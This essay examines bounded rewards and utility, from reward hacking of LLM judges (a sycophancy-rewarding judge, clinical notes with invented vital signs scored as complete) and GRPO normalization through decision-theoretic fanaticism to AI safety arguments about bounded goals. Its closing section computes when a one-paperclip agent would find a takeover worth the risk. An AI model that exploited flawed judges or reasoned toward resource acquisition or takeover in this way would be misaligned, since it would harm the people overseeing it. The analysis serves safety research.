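An exploit doesn't need a score of 20 to take over. Dandapanthula and colleagues analyze a simple model in which the error is small and bounded. The true reward is 0 for a good output and −1 for a bad one. The judge gives 0 to the good output but mistakenly gives every bad output a slightly higher score, γ. The reference policy produces bad outputs with a total probability of ε. After optimization, their share is

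ε · exp(γ/β) / [ 1 − ε + ε · exp(γ/β) ]

If bad outputs start at one in a thousand and γ is 0.1, the judge's mean squared error on ordinary outputs is about 0.001, so it would look accurate in a routine check. Yet bad outputs make up half of the optimized policy's outputs at a β of 0.014, and nearly all of them at half that β. With a smaller γ, this still happens, but at a lower β. When γ equals the full range of the reward, the formula gives the worst case that the exp(B/β) guarantee must cover.

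The same thing happened with a judge built from a language model. Dandapanthula and colleagues asked a model trivia questions after the user had suggested a wrong answer. The model also received the relevant facts, so before tilting it chose the wrong answer only 3.1% of the time. The researchers instructed the judge, which gave scores between −1 and 1, to reward agreement with the user. Each question had only two possible answers, so they could calculate the exponential tilt exactly. The error rate rose as β fell, reaching 6% at β = 1, 13% at 0.5, 38% at 0.25 and 90% at 0.125. The experiment shows that a bounded score offers little protection once a judge has such a flaw, but not how common such flaws are, since this judge was sycophantic by design.

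Their other experiment used a more natural flaw. A language model wrote clinical notes from conversations between doctors and patients, and a second model scored the notes for completeness on a scale from 0 to 1. In one conversation, the doctor said only that the patient's vital signs looked completely normal. The note listed a blood pressure of 120/80, a heart rate of 72 and several other invented figures, and the second model gave it a perfect score.

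Because notes like this are rare at first, checking a sample of ordinary ones is unlikely to reveal the problem. The proposed remedy, envelope sampling, changes which outputs experts check. For each output, it computes the highest probability the output could reach after optimization against any reward function reasonably close to the judge's scores. It then selects outputs for checking in proportion to that maximum. In practice, one can optimize a model against the flawed judge, draw outputs from it, and keep a larger fraction of those that are still rare under the model.

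In the simple model with K different bad outputs, envelope sampling needs on the order of K log K labels to find them all, and no other way of choosing outputs can do substantially better. Sampling from the reference policy needs about 1/ε times as many. The trivia experiment matched this prediction. Labeling every answer took an average of 450 draws with envelope sampling and more than 14,000 from the original model. With β at 0.25, correcting the judge on the answers labeled in the first 256 draws cut the error rate from 38% to 2% with envelope sampling, but only to 33% with sampling from the original model.

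For the clinical notes, another model revised the judge's scoring rules after seeing eight labeled notes. When the eight notes came from the original model, training raised the share of notes with at least three invented vital signs from 1.6% to 19.8%. When they came from envelope sampling, the share fell to 1.0%. The exact figures are uncertain because a language model stood in for physicians in these evaluations and each method had only three training runs.

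A simpler method, labeling outputs from the model already optimized against the judge, worked about as well on the clinical notes. It did much worse in a simulation where the judge overrated four bad outputs by different amounts. The optimized model mostly produced the most overrated one, so the other three went uncorrected and could each become the main output in turn. Unlike squashing, these methods change which outputs score highest, so they can change the limit as well as slow the approach to it.

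### Methods that ignore the range of the reward

Best-of-n sampling has no β for a bound to interact with, and squashing the scores can't affect it because it uses only their order. Its optimization pressure depends on n. An answer's rank here is the share of the reference policy's answers that score below it. The winner ranks below u only if all n drafts do, which happens with probability uⁿ. With 64 drafts, as Gui and colleagues point out, about half of the winners come from the top 1% of answers.

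In the example with three kinds of answers, best-of-64 returns a good answer 99% of the time and an exploit 0.6% of the time. Exploits make up half of the output only when n reaches about 6,900. These figures are the same for raw and sigmoid scores. *Variational Best-of-N Alignment* (2024) trains a model to imitate best-of-n, and squashing doesn't affect its objective because it also uses only ranks. Aminian and colleagues study a softer version of best-of-n that picks among the drafts at random, with weights proportional to exp(r/β). Squashing affects this version, although it becomes ordinary best-of-n as β approaches zero.

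Some training algorithms cancel a change of range automatically. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a popular algorithm for training models to reason, samples a group of answers to the same prompt. It subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. This standardized reward, called the advantage, determines how strongly training raises or lowers the answer's probability. Here are the advantages for a group of eight answers from the earlier example:

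| | Raw scores | Raw scores divided by 20 | Sigmoid scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four typical answers | −0.51 | −0.51 | −0.98 |
| Three good answers | −0.20 | −0.20 | +0.84 |
| One exploit | +2.62 | +2.62 | +1.41 |

Dividing by 20 brings every score between 0 and 1 but doesn't change the advantages. *ViRA* (2026) proves that this holds for any positive rescaling or shift of a group's rewards, and *SetGRPO* (2026) confirms in experiments that the resulting updates stay the same. Bounding rewards by rescaling them therefore doesn't affect GRPO's updates.

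*Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) points out that standardizing removes only shifts and rescalings, so it can't fully undo a nonlinear squashing function. In this example, the exploit's raw score raises the average so much that good answers fall below it and training makes them less likely, whereas with sigmoid scores training makes them more likely.

Standardization also bounds advantages. According to *Dual-Channel Robust Group-Relative Policy Optimization via Advantage and Sequence-Weight Estimation* (2026), no advantage in a group of G answers can exceed √(G − 1), which is 2.65 for a group of eight. If the exploit scored 2,000 instead of 20, its advantage would barely rise. But the larger score would inflate the standard deviation and shrink the gap in advantage between good and typical answers from 0.31 to 0.003, so training would provide almost no signal about which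 ordinary answers are better.

Near a ceiling, dividing by the standard deviation causes the opposite problem. *ViRA* considers a group of 12 answers in which 11 receive the same reward and one receives a different reward. That one answer's advantage has a magnitude of 3.32, however small the difference. Suppose 11 helpful answers each earn 0.9975 under a sigmoid and a more flattering one earns 0.9991. The flattering answer gets an advantage of +3.32, while a right answer in a group that is half right and half wrong gets only +1. The sigmoid is supposed to make further gains near the ceiling nearly worthless, but standardization restores their value.

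*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) identifies the treatment of the standard deviation as the main difference between these three common methods. Dr. GRPO does not divide by the standard deviation, so the size of a reward difference still affects the update.

### Whether β gets small enough to matter

A defender of bounded rewards can reply that nobody needs to reach this limit. Designers fix β or stop training after a set number of steps. In the three-answer example, any β between about 0.03 and 0.17 gives mostly good answers under the sigmoid, while raw scores give almost nothing but exploits. A bound that prevents failure at the settings people use is valuable even if it fails at others.

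Theoretical work supports this reply. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) models training on tests that sometimes misgrade answers. Without a KL penalty, if the test passes wrong answers more often than right ones, the policy collapses completely onto wrong answers. Giving the penalty any weight β above zero prevents total collapse, but the share of right answers that survives shrinks roughly in proportion to β, so a tiny penalty helps little. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that the penalty only opposes a pressure that comes from maximizing expected reward, and that it needs careful tuning to succeed.

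Designers usually lack the information they need to tune β. The β at which an exploit takes over depends on how common the exploit was at the start and how far it outscores good answers. With the exp(B/β) guarantee, designers don't need to know the score difference, but they still need to know the starting frequency. The guarantee is much more reassuring for exploits that begin at one in a million than for ordinary flattery, which may begin at several percent.

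Keeping β fixed may also restrain the policy less than it seems. The guarantee is relative to the original reference policy, which Kang keeps unchanged throughout training. If a company trains in rounds and uses the latest chatbot as each round's reference, the tilts multiply. Ten rounds on the same reward with β at 1 have the same optimum as one round with β at 0.1, so the largest possible multiplier for a reward between 0 and 1 is about 22,000 instead of 2.7. Dymetman notes that some recent work on reasoning models drops the KL penalty, in which case the guarantee doesn't apply and only the limited amount of training limits how far the policy moves.

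Stopping early can work, but only if someone knows when to stop. In the clinical-note experiment, with a judge revised on the basis of ordinary notes, training did no visible harm for the first 32 updates, and only 0.5% of notes contained three or more invented vital signs. After 64 updates, 15% did, and the notes' overall quality had fallen from 0.65 to 0.59. But the original judge's completeness score rose at every check, from 0.83 before training to 0.84, 0.86 and finally 0.88 after 128 updates, so an engineer who watched only that score would have had no reason to stop.

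## The decision-theoretic case for bounded utility, and its costs

The debate over bounded utility is much older than the one over bounded reward. Decision theorists ask whether a rational agent can value outcomes without any upper limit, a debate that began in the eighteenth century with a coin game.

### The St. Petersburg game

A casino flips a fair coin until it lands heads. It pays $2 if heads comes up on the first flip, $4 if it first comes up on the second, $8 on the third, and so on, doubling each time. The average payoff is

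(1/2 · $2) + (1/4 · $4) + (1/8 · $8) + … = $1 + $1 + $1 + …

This sum grows without limit, so someone who maximizes expected money should pay any amount for a ticket, even though seven tickets in eight pay $8 or less.

Daniel Bernoulli's answer, published in 1738, was that an extra dollar matters less to someone who already has many. If the utility of a payoff is its logarithm, the expected utility of the game is 2 · log 2, which equals log 4, and the ticket is worth the same as $4 for certain. (This simple version ignores the player's other wealth, which Bernoulli included.)

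The logarithm rises slowly but has no upper limit, so larger prizes bring the problem back, as Karl Menger pointed out in 1934. Suppose the casino pays e² dollars (about $7) for heads on the first flip, e⁴ ($55) on the second, e⁸ ($2,981) on the third and e¹⁶ (nearly $9 million) on the fourth. The logarithms of these prizes are 2, 4, 8 and 16, so the expected utility is infinite again. The casino can do the same with any utility function that has no upper limit, because it can always find a prize with a utility of at least 2ⁿ for the nth flip. It can't do this if the function has an upper limit, as does the CARA function that economists use for wealth.

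*Against Anti-Fanaticism* (Tarsney, 2023) notes that Menger preferred to give very small probabilities less weight. He did not conclude that utility must be bounded, though many later theorists did.

### What a ceiling commits an agent to

Rescaling a utility function only changes its units, and it never makes an unbounded function bounded. Squashing the function into a finite range does impose a ceiling, but it also changes which gambles the agent accepts.

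Suppose an agent's utility is 0 for dying tonight and 0.9 for a long, happy life, with a ceiling of 1. This agent will never swap the happy life for a gamble that carries more than a 10% chance of dying tonight, whatever the prize. An agent whose utility has no ceiling would accept even a one-in-a-trillion chance of survival if the prize were good enough.

The second agent's preferences fit fanaticism, the thesis that a tiny chance of a good enough outcome is better than any modest good for certain. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, call nearly the same property recklessness. They call the opposite property timidity, which means that in some cases no increase in a prize can make up for a slight drop in the chance of winning it. For an agent that maximizes expected utility, recklessness amounts to having no upper bound on utility, and timidity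 to having one.

Utility can be bounded even if value is not. Someone might value the billionth life saved exactly as much as the first and still have a utility function that levels off. The leveling off would then reflect extreme caution about risk. This makes bounded utility easier to accept for people who find it absurd that saving lives could become less important as the number grows, but they still have to defend the caution.

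### Savage's axioms

One argument for bounded utility comes from Leonard Savage's axioms for consistent preferences among acts, where an act is any assignment of outcomes to possible states of the world. Savage derived an agent's probabilities and utilities from its preferences. Peter Fishburn later proved that the axioms imply bounded utility. Savage had not known this when he wrote the axioms, and he added the result to the second edition of his book.

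Unbounded utility conflicts with Savage's axioms. One of them says that a gamble at least as good as every possible outcome of another gamble is at least as good as that gamble. If utility had no ceiling, there would be a St. Petersburg game better than any single prize. A second game with a larger prize for heads on the first flip, and the same prizes otherwise, must be better than the first, since it sometimes pays more and never pays less. But the first game is better than every prize in the second, so the axiom implies that it is at least as good as the second game, which is a contradiction.

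In the forum post *Utility need not be bounded*, Kennaway takes the bound implied by Savage's axioms as a reason to doubt the axioms, and blames the way they handle infinity. Kennaway's alternative axioms begin with acts that have finitely many outcomes, then add acts with infinitely many outcomes as limits of these. Everything that satisfies Savage's axioms also satisfies the new ones, with the same probabilities and utilities, but the new axioms allow unbounded utility as well.

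Kennaway compares this to the way mathematicians define the area under a curve. They start with simple curves, extend the definition as far as limits allow, and accept that some curves have no area. They don't impose a maximum on numbers to avoid those curves. In the same way, Kennaway gives the St. Petersburg game infinite utility and leaves out wilder games, such as one whose prizes alternate between gains and losses.

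A commenter objected that leaving out troublesome games is like claiming to have beaten an impossibility theorem about voting after ruling out the elections that cause trouble. Kennaway replied that Savage's axioms rule out even more, including games that seem harmless, such as one whose utilities grow by equal steps and whose average utility is finite.

The new axioms have their own drawback, since they can leave an agent indifferent to a guaranteed improvement. The Petrograd game gives one more unit of utility than the St. Petersburg game however the coin lands, but both have infinite utility in Kennaway's system, so neither is preferable. Most people would call a preference for guaranteed improvements basic to rational choice. Still, the system shows that preferences can generate probabilities and utilities without a bound on utility. The bound comes from also requiring infinite games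 to obey rules that work for finite ones.

### Agents that lose for certain

A better reason to keep those rules would be that agents who break them do badly by their own standards. Vann McGee tried to show this with a series of bets, which *Uncommon Utilitarianism #3*, a forum essay in favor of bounded utility, describes. Here is a version with a coin that someone flips until it lands heads, with all amounts in units of utility:

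- Bet 1 pays 3 if heads comes up on the first flip and costs 1 otherwise.
- Bet 2 costs 4 if heads comes up on the first flip, pays 12 if it first comes up on the second, and is off otherwise.
- Bet 3 costs 13 if heads first comes up on the second flip, pays 34 if it first comes up on the third, and is off otherwise.

The series continues in the same pattern. Each bet has an expected gain of 1, so an agent that maximizes expected utility takes it. But whenever the agent wins a bet, it loses slightly more on the next one. An agent that takes all the bets loses 1 if heads comes up on the first flip and 2 if it comes up later. The prizes have to keep growing, so a ceiling on utility would end the series.

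The weakness of this argument is that nobody can take infinitely many bets, and any finite number of them has a positive expected value. A commenter on the essay compared the series to −1 + 2 − 3 + 4 − …, which seems to add up to plus or minus infinity depending on how you group the terms. The usual response is that the series has no sum.

In *Infinite Prospects*, Russell and Isaacs (2020) show how only two decisions can lead to a guaranteed loss. Their character Lin values every dollar equally and holds a St. Petersburg ticket, A. A stranger offers Lin $100 plus ticket B, which depends on a different coin, in exchange for A. Lin would have to spend $50 on a taxi to make the trade. Before the trip, the two tickets look alike and the $100 more than covers the fare, so Lin sets off.

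On the stranger's porch, she learns that B has paid $16. The trade would now bring her $116, but her own ticket is still worth more to her than any finite sum, so she keeps it and goes home $50 poorer. The same would have happened whatever B had paid, because any payout would be finite, so she would have been better off staying home in every case.

Planning ahead doesn't solve her problem. In another version, the stranger will visit Lin, tell her what her ticket A has paid, and offer her B in exchange for A and $100. Lin can see that she will accept no matter what A has paid. She now considers that a bad trade, so she pays $50 to avoid the meeting and the free information that comes with it. She would have done better to attend and keep her ticket.

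### Countable Independence

Russell and Isaacs trace Lin's trouble to her violation of a principle called Countable Independence. The principle applies to two lists of gambles, X₁, X₂, … and Y₁, Y₂, …, where each Y is at least as good as the X in the same position. If one lottery gives you one of the Xs, and another gives you the corresponding Y with the same probability, then the second lottery is at least as good as the first. It is strictly better if any Y with a positive probability is strictly better than its X.

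The St. Petersburg game, X, violates this rule. X is a lottery over its own prizes, but it is also trivially a lottery in which every outcome is a ticket for X. Since X is better than each of its prizes, Countable Independence implies that X is strictly better than itself.

Standard expected utility theory already assumes this principle for finite lists. Russell and Isaacs argue that the usual reasons for the finite version, such as avoiding guaranteed losses and never paying to stay ignorant, apply equally to the infinite one. Questions with infinitely many possible answers can be ordinary, since nobody could list everything they might see when they look out of a window. A comment on the forum post *Why I'm a fanatic* argues that defenders of fanaticism who make an exception for infinite cases weaken the finite principles their own arguments rely on.

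Some philosophers reply that Lin is rational at each moment but can't control her later self, just as one player in a game can't bind the other. Russell and Isaacs point out that this reply would also excuse agents who violate the finite version of the principle. That seems right, so people who accept orthodox decision theory can't use the reply to defend Lin while rejecting it in the finite case.

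The argument supports a condition slightly weaker than a bound, which Russell and Isaacs call Limitedness. It rules out any endless sequence of prospects, each at least twice as good as the one before, relative to some baseline. Their example is Maggie, who can go to the aquarium, go to the park or stay home. She prefers any increase in her chance of the aquarium, however small, to any increase in her chance of the park. No ordinary utility function describes her, because the aquarium would have to be infinitely better than the park. Yet she satisfies Countable Independence and never falls into Lin's trap. If an ordinary utility function can describe an agent's preferences, however, the principle does require that function to be bounded.

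Russell and Isaacs end undecided, partly because of two examples from other philosophers. The first is Methuselah, who says he would choose any chance of extra life over a dollar, however small the chance, if it offered enough extra years. This sounds reasonable, but it requires unbounded utility. The second is McGee's objection to bounds. If utility levels off, a person should give up a thousand years of perfect happiness for a Snickers bar today, provided the happiness would start far enough in the future. This assumes that the pleasure of the Snickers bar adds the same utility whatever happens later. Russell and Isaacs find the Snickers preference weird and Methuselah's preference fine, even though Methuselah can be led into the same losses as Lin.

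### Pascal's mugging

A more practical argument for bounds is that they protect an agent from absurd demands. In Pascal's mugging, a stranger asks for $5 and threatens to use otherworldly powers to create an unimaginable number of suffering people if you refuse. You don't believe the threat, but you can't give it a probability of zero. If each additional victim makes the outcome worse by the same amount, the stranger can make paying the better choice in expectation by naming a large enough number.

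An agent with bounded utility can refuse to pay when a threat is improbable enough. If the worst possible outcome is only a billion times as bad as losing $5, the agent should never pay $5 to avoid a threat that has less than a one-in-a-billion chance of being carried out. This reasoning requires a lower bound on utility for threats and an upper bound for promises of fantastic rewards.

Fanaticism is even stranger when infinite rewards are possible. Beckstead and Thomas show that a reckless agent should prefer any chance of an infinite payoff, however tiny, to any certain finite payoff. The agent would already give up a thousand happy years for a one-in-a-trillion chance of some enormous but finite lifespan, and the same chance of living forever is at least as good. It would therefore take the finite reward only if it had proof that eternal life was impossible.

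Fanatics would face the same problem even if they gave up expected utility theory. Beckstead and Thomas build a new St. Petersburg game directly from recklessness, choosing each prize so that a small chance of it is better than the previous prize for certain. Given an ordinary dominance principle, this game is again better than any prize it can pay out.

One alternative is to keep unbounded utility and ignore tiny probabilities. But ten more years of happy life could unfold in countless slightly different ways, each with a tiny probability, so a rule that ignored each of them would ignore the whole prospect. Beckstead and Thomas avoid this problem by ignoring only the best and worst tails of a gamble, except to break ties. However, if the cutoff is one in 100,000, a chance just below it of creating 10⁸⁰ good lives counts for no more than a chance just above it of creating one.

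Another option is to keep utility unbounded but assume that enormous outcomes are correspondingly unlikely. A commenter on *Uncommon Utilitarianism #3* imagines that each planet is worth 1 unit of utility and that the chance of a universe with exactly n planets is 1/2ⁿ. Utility then has no upper limit, but its expected value is only 2. The author replied that such an assumption builds a very strange prejudice against large numbers into one's beliefs.

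The same discussion raised the awkward question of where defenders of bounds should put the ceiling. A ceiling low enough to matter in practice makes the agent look indifferent to large numbers of lives, while an astronomically high one lets it behave almost exactly like an unbounded agent in any situation it is likely to meet. The arguments from Savage and Lin don't help with this choice, because any finite ceiling satisfies them.

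### The price of refusing a tiny risk

Beckstead and Thomas open their paper with a story that shows a drawback of a low ceiling on utility. You are about to die, but you have a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for one that gives you ten years with probability 0.999, then a hundred years with probability 0.999², and so on. Each trade multiplies the years by ten and lowers the chance by 0.1%. After 50,000 trades, you hold a ticket for 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years with less than a 1 in 10²¹ chance of working, and you die that night.

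The table shows how these deals look to an agent with the bounded utility function x/(x + 100), where x is the number of happy years.

| Deal | Happy years | Chance of getting them | Expected years | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100% | 1 | 0.00990 |
| 2 | 100 | 99.8% | 99.8 | 0.49900 |
| 4 | 10,000 | 99.6% | 9,960 | 0.98614 |
| 5 | 100,000 | 99.5% | 99,501 | 0.99402 |
| 6 | 1,000,000 | 99.4% | 994,015 | 0.99392 |

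The agent accepts five trades and stops, which looks much wiser than accepting all 50,000. But it refuses the sixth trade because it values a million years barely more than 100,000. It would refuse even if the devil offered 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years at the same odds, since its utility is already so close to 1 that no prize could make up for another 0.1% risk. Replacing the 100 in the formula with 10 billion only postpones the refusal to the fourteenth trade.

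Another case from Beckstead and Thomas removes the large loss, which answers the objection that gambling with 100,000 happy years is a serious matter even at odds of 999 to 1. Suppose 10¹⁰ years of happiness bring you extremely close to your utility ceiling, and someone tosses a fair coin. Under the first option, heads gives you 10¹⁰ happy years and tails gives you an hour of misery. Under the second, heads gives you 10⁸⁰ happy years and tails gives you an hour and one second of misery. If you are close enough to the ceiling, the extra second outweighs all the extra years, and you should take the first option. Tiny probabilities can't explain this odd result, because the coin is fair.

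### How much good exists elsewhere

A bounded agent's choices can also depend on events it can't influence. Suppose its utility is L/(L + 1 billion), where L is the number of happy lives anywhere in the universe. There is a 50% chance that a distant galaxy contains a trillion happy lives. If it doesn't, no happy lives exist. The agent can choose between two projects:

- Project B creates a trillion happy lives here with a probability of 0.1%, and succeeds only if the distant galaxy is empty.
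- Project C creates 10⁵⁰ happy lives here with a probability of 50%, and succeeds only if the distant galaxy is full.

Project C is 500 times as likely to succeed as Project B and would create vastly more lives. But in the cases where C succeeds, utility would already be 0.999 without it, so C can raise expected utility by at most 0.0005. Project B raises it by about 0.001, so the agent chooses B. If the agent knew that the distant galaxy was empty, and each project's chance of success was unchanged, it would value C about 500 times as highly as B.

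Beckstead and Thomas describe a more extreme case in which the better project is a trillion times as likely to succeed and creates a trillion times as many lives. They argue that every timid theory gives the wrong answer in some case like this, at least if good lives count equally wherever they are. Philosophers have also called this an Egyptology objection, because an agent that follows a timid theory might have to find out how well the ancient Egyptians lived before deciding what to do today.

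This dependence can bring back the long shots that a bound was supposed to remove. In a case that Beckstead and Thomas call Lingering Doubt, a utopia has good evidence that its past was as happy as its present, but a conspiracy might have falsified the records. One policy would modestly benefit everyone alive if the records are true. Another would benefit only a few people, and only if the records were falsified. A bounded agent may choose the second policy, because if the records are true, the world is already so good that more benefits would barely increase the agent's utility, so it focuses on the unlikely case where they would increase it more.

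I find it hard to dismiss these cases as mere curiosities of large numbers.

### The continuum argument for fanaticism

The devil's trades also supply an argument *for* fanaticism. *In defence of fanaticism* (Wilkinson, 2022) considers a donor who can either save one life for certain or fund speculative research with a tiny chance of creating infinitely many blissful lives. Most people would save the life, but Wilkinson defends funding the research, or at least the principle that enough finite value could justify such a choice.

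A forum *Summary* of the paper sets out the continuum argument with steps of about one in a million. The argument starts with a certain benefit, replaces it with a much larger benefit that has a probability of 0.999999, then with a still larger one that has a probability of 0.999999², and so on. Each replacement seems to be an improvement, but after about 21 million of them, the chance of getting anything is below one in a billion. If each gamble is better than the one before it, the last is better than the first, which leads to fanaticism.

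The argument depends on two principles. Under Transitivity, if one gamble is better than a second and the second is better than a third, the first is better than the third. Under Minimal Tradeoffs, a large enough increase in payoff can always make up for some slight decrease in its probability. A defender of bounded utility rejects Minimal Tradeoffs, as the agent in the table did at the sixth trade.

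Beckstead and Thomas offer a version in which refusing is harder. A rescue mechanism has a 10% chance of being activated, in which case it saves 1,000 lives. Engineers can change it so that it saves 10,000 lives, except in 1% of activations, when it saves 999. A further change would raise the larger number to 100,000 and lower the smaller one to 998. Each change multiplies the number of lives saved in 99% of activations by ten and reduces the number saved in the other 1% by one. After 1,000 changes, the mechanism saves 10¹⁰⁰³ lives in 99% of activations and nobody in the rest. A theory that ranks the original mechanism above this one has to count at least one of the changes as making things worse, and it is hard to say which one a sensible person would refuse.

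Defenders of fanaticism also question the intuitions against it. Russell and Isaacs mention an experiment in which people were willing to pay no more to save 20,000 birds than to save 2,000, so gut reactions to enormous payoffs may be unreliable. Barrett, in *In Defence of Moderation*, replies that opposition to fanaticism grows stronger with reflection, which one wouldn't expect if it were only a bias.

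Neither side can appeal to intuition alone, because each accepts something that looks absurd. The fanatic gives up a certain good for almost certain failure, and the bounded agent refuses an improvement that requires almost no sacrifice. The argument from Lin's losses seems to me to favor the bounded agent, but only for people who trust principles about infinite games more than their own judgment about the mechanism.

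### Why a bound doesn't remove fanaticism in general

Tarsney argues that bounded utility doesn't fully deliver what opponents of fanaticism want. Their standard examples compare a guaranteed good with a tiny chance of an enormous one. Real decisions more often involve a small *change* in a probability that is already substantial. A voter, for example, slightly raises a candidate's chance of winning, which may already be close to 50%. Someone who thinks it irrational to sacrifice a solid benefit for a tiny chance of a huge gain should presumably also object to sacrificing it for a tiny increase in the probability of such a gain.

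Tarsney calls this broader view General Anti-Fanaticism. Stated positively, the view is that for some improvement and some probability p above zero, making that improvement to every possible outcome is always preferable to shifting a probability of p or less from a worse outcome to a better one, however far apart those two outcomes are.

He then proves that this view conflicts with three modest principles, namely that every outcome could be better, that a better outcome for certain is preferable to a worse one for certain, and that strict preferences are never circular. The table illustrates the proof with three equally likely states and a p of one-third, which is far too large to be realistic but keeps the table small. Each entry is the number of times the improvement has been applied to the same starting outcome.

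| Gamble | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| P0 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| P1 | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| P2 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| P3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Each step down the table adds one improvement in every state but takes four away in a single state. Since that state has a probability of only one-third, an agent that follows General Anti-Fanaticism accepts every step, preferring P1 to P0, P2 to P1 and P3 to P2. But P3 gives three improvements for certain and P0 gives four, so the agent also prefers P0 to P3. With a p of one in a million, the table would need a million states, and the agent would still end up with one improvement fewer than it started with.

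An agent that maximizes a bounded utility function never has circular preferences, so if it also satisfies the other two principles, it must violate General Anti-Fanaticism. Suppose, for example, that a flourishing future has a utility of almost 1, early human extinction has a utility of 0.1, and the risk of extinction is 1%. The agent can either provide a guaranteed benefit or lower the extinction risk by one in a billion. The benefit adds 10⁻⁸ to utility if humanity dies out early, but only 10⁻¹² if it flourishes, because utility is then already so close to its upper bound. The benefit raises expected utility by about 10⁻¹⁰. Lowering the risk raises it by about nine times as much, so the agent chooses the tiny change in probability.

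If extinction had otherwise been certain, the same agent would have chosen the certain benefit, which would then have an expected gain of 10⁻⁸. An agent with bounded utility therefore rejects the long shot in the kind of case philosophers usually discuss, but accepts it in a kind that is probably more common.

The agent could come closer to General Anti-Fanaticism if it could reach its utility ceiling. Tarsney considers a utility function that is flat above some point, so that any outcome at least as good as a trillion long, happy lives has the maximum utility. The agent would then ignore further improvements when comparing gambles. Even if it could have either world for certain, it would not prefer a better world to one that had just reached the ceiling. Tarsney finds this implausible.

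He concludes that people who dislike fanaticism should allow preferences to have gaps, so that an agent need not rank every such trade in advance, rather than claim that rationality forbids fanaticism in every form. *Small Probabilities and High Stakes* (Tarsney 2026) develops this into the view that rationality permits a range of attitudes to extreme risks and rules out only the most sweeping versions of fanaticism and its opposite.

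### Gambles and the ranking of outcomes

Every argument in this debate concerns which gambles an agent should accept, given how good it takes each outcome to be. Tarsney explicitly treats the comparison of outcomes as settled before comparing gambles. Bounding utility doesn't make the comparison of outcomes correct. Imagine an agent that likes misery and has a utility of m/(m + 100) for m years of it. This agent can satisfy Savage's axioms and Countable Independence, stay out of Lin's taxi and turn down a mugger who promises it endless suffering. It still ranks every outcome the wrong way round, and the bound alone doesn't determine how far it would go to get the outcomes it likes.

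## Why an agent with a bounded goal might still act without limit

How far an agent goes to get an outcome depends on what it would gain from extra effort. The standard example in AI safety is a machine whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It can always make more by taking over another factory, and eventually the rest of the world. A natural response is to tell the machine to make only one paperclip.

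### The case for a modest goal

Suppose an agent's utility is 1 if at least one paperclip exists and 0 otherwise, and it has a working paperclip machine beside it. Even if the agent could defeat every army on Earth, conquest would give it no more utility than using the machine. Using the machine is also quicker and less likely to go wrong. An agent should choose the ordinary way to reach its maximum utility if that is easier than the violent way.

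Supporters of this idea add that people can put most useful jobs in this form. Instead of asking for something "as cheaply as possible", they can set a budget. An owner who needs another paperclip can run the agent again. The cap needn't be low. A trillion paperclips would already flood the market, so a cap at that number wouldn't hurt a manufacturer, yet it removes nearly everything an agent could gain by turning planets into paperclips. Some jobs fit this form badly, though, such as planning a country's power grid over 50 years, which would be hard to divide into small tasks that end quickly.

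### Raising the probability of success

Nick Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* (2014) that an agent with a bounded goal might still act without limit, because it can never be completely sure that it has met the goal. It might have miscounted its paperclips or have a false memory. *Superintelligence 12*, a reading-group summary, describes an agent that wants ten paperclips and nothing else. Even when the tenth seems to be finished, checking the count again is worth more to the agent than stopping. It can build better sensors, guard the paperclips and acquire more computers to look for mistakes, all of which use resources that people need. Bostrom called this failure infrastructure profusion.

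In the talk *AI Alignment*, Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute makes the same point with the enchanted broom from Disney's *Fantasia*. The broom's utility is 1 if a cauldron is full and 0 if it is empty. However full the cauldron looks, adding another bucket of water makes success very slightly more likely, and so does making extra brooms that would carry on if someone stopped the first. In *Ensuring Smarter-than-human Intelligence Has a Positive Outcome*, Soares (2017) attributed this to the use of expected utility. The score for each outcome is bounded, but an agent with spare resources can always use them to make success a little more likely.

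Suppose the agent is 99% sure that it has made its paperclip. An inspection would catch nine out of ten failures, and the agent could then make a replacement. Inspecting therefore raises the chance of success from 99% to 99.9%, which adds 0.009 to expected utility. If the inspection is free, the agent always inspects. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) connects this behavior to I. J. Good's theorem that free information never has negative value for an agent that maximizes expected utility. The information may still have no value, since an inspection helps only if the agent could act on a bad result.

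A utility penalty for each action ends the process. Suppose every inspection cuts the remaining chance of failure to a tenth and carries a penalty of 0.001. The first inspection adds 0.009 in utility before the penalty, so the agent makes it. The second would add only 0.0009, so the agent stops. If the penalty were a hundred times smaller, the agent would make only two more inspections.

Bostrom's argument therefore assumes that the agent has almost no reason to avoid extra effort. People stop checking because they have other things to do, but an agent that values only a paperclip has no other use for its time. Electricity, land and human lives matter to it only if its utility function includes them or if losing them endangers the paperclip. Yudkowsky considers subtracting the agent's impact on the world from its utility, which would give it a reason to limit its effort, but impact is hard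 to define. An agent that tried to cure cancer with as little impact as possible might make sure that the patients died anyway, to keep the death statistics unchanged.

An agent with a bounded goal won't necessarily try to take over the world, even if it has no reason to save effort. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) observes that most people sometimes pursue money or other forms of power, but few rob banks and hardly anyone seeks permanent control over humanity. The usefulness of some power doesn't show that an agent would seek a catastrophic amount of it. Showing that requires a separate argument, which for the one-paperclip agent depends on how risky a takeover would be.

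### When a takeover is worth the risk

Suppose the agent is 99% sure of having its paperclip if it behaves. A successful takeover would raise that to 99.99%, while a failed one would leave it with no paperclip. If a takeover succeeds with probability p, attempting one has an expected utility of 0.9999p, which is better than 0.99 only if p is above about 99.01%.

By comparison, an agent that values every paperclip equally and could make a trillion of them after a takeover would attempt one even if its chance of success were only about one in a trillion. A ceiling on reward greatly deters an agent that might fail, but it doesn't deter one that is certain to succeed, because even a gain of 0.0099 is worth having if the agent gives up nothing to get it.

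The calculation also assumes that failure destroys everything the agent values. If the paperclip is already in a drawer, people might respond to a failed takeover by switching the agent off and leaving the paperclip there. The table shows how the required chance of success changes.

| Chance that the paperclip exists after a failed takeover | Chance of success needed |
|---|---|
| 0% | 99.01% |
| 50% | 98.02% |
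| 90% | 90.09% |
| 98% | 50.25% |
| 99% | any chance at all |

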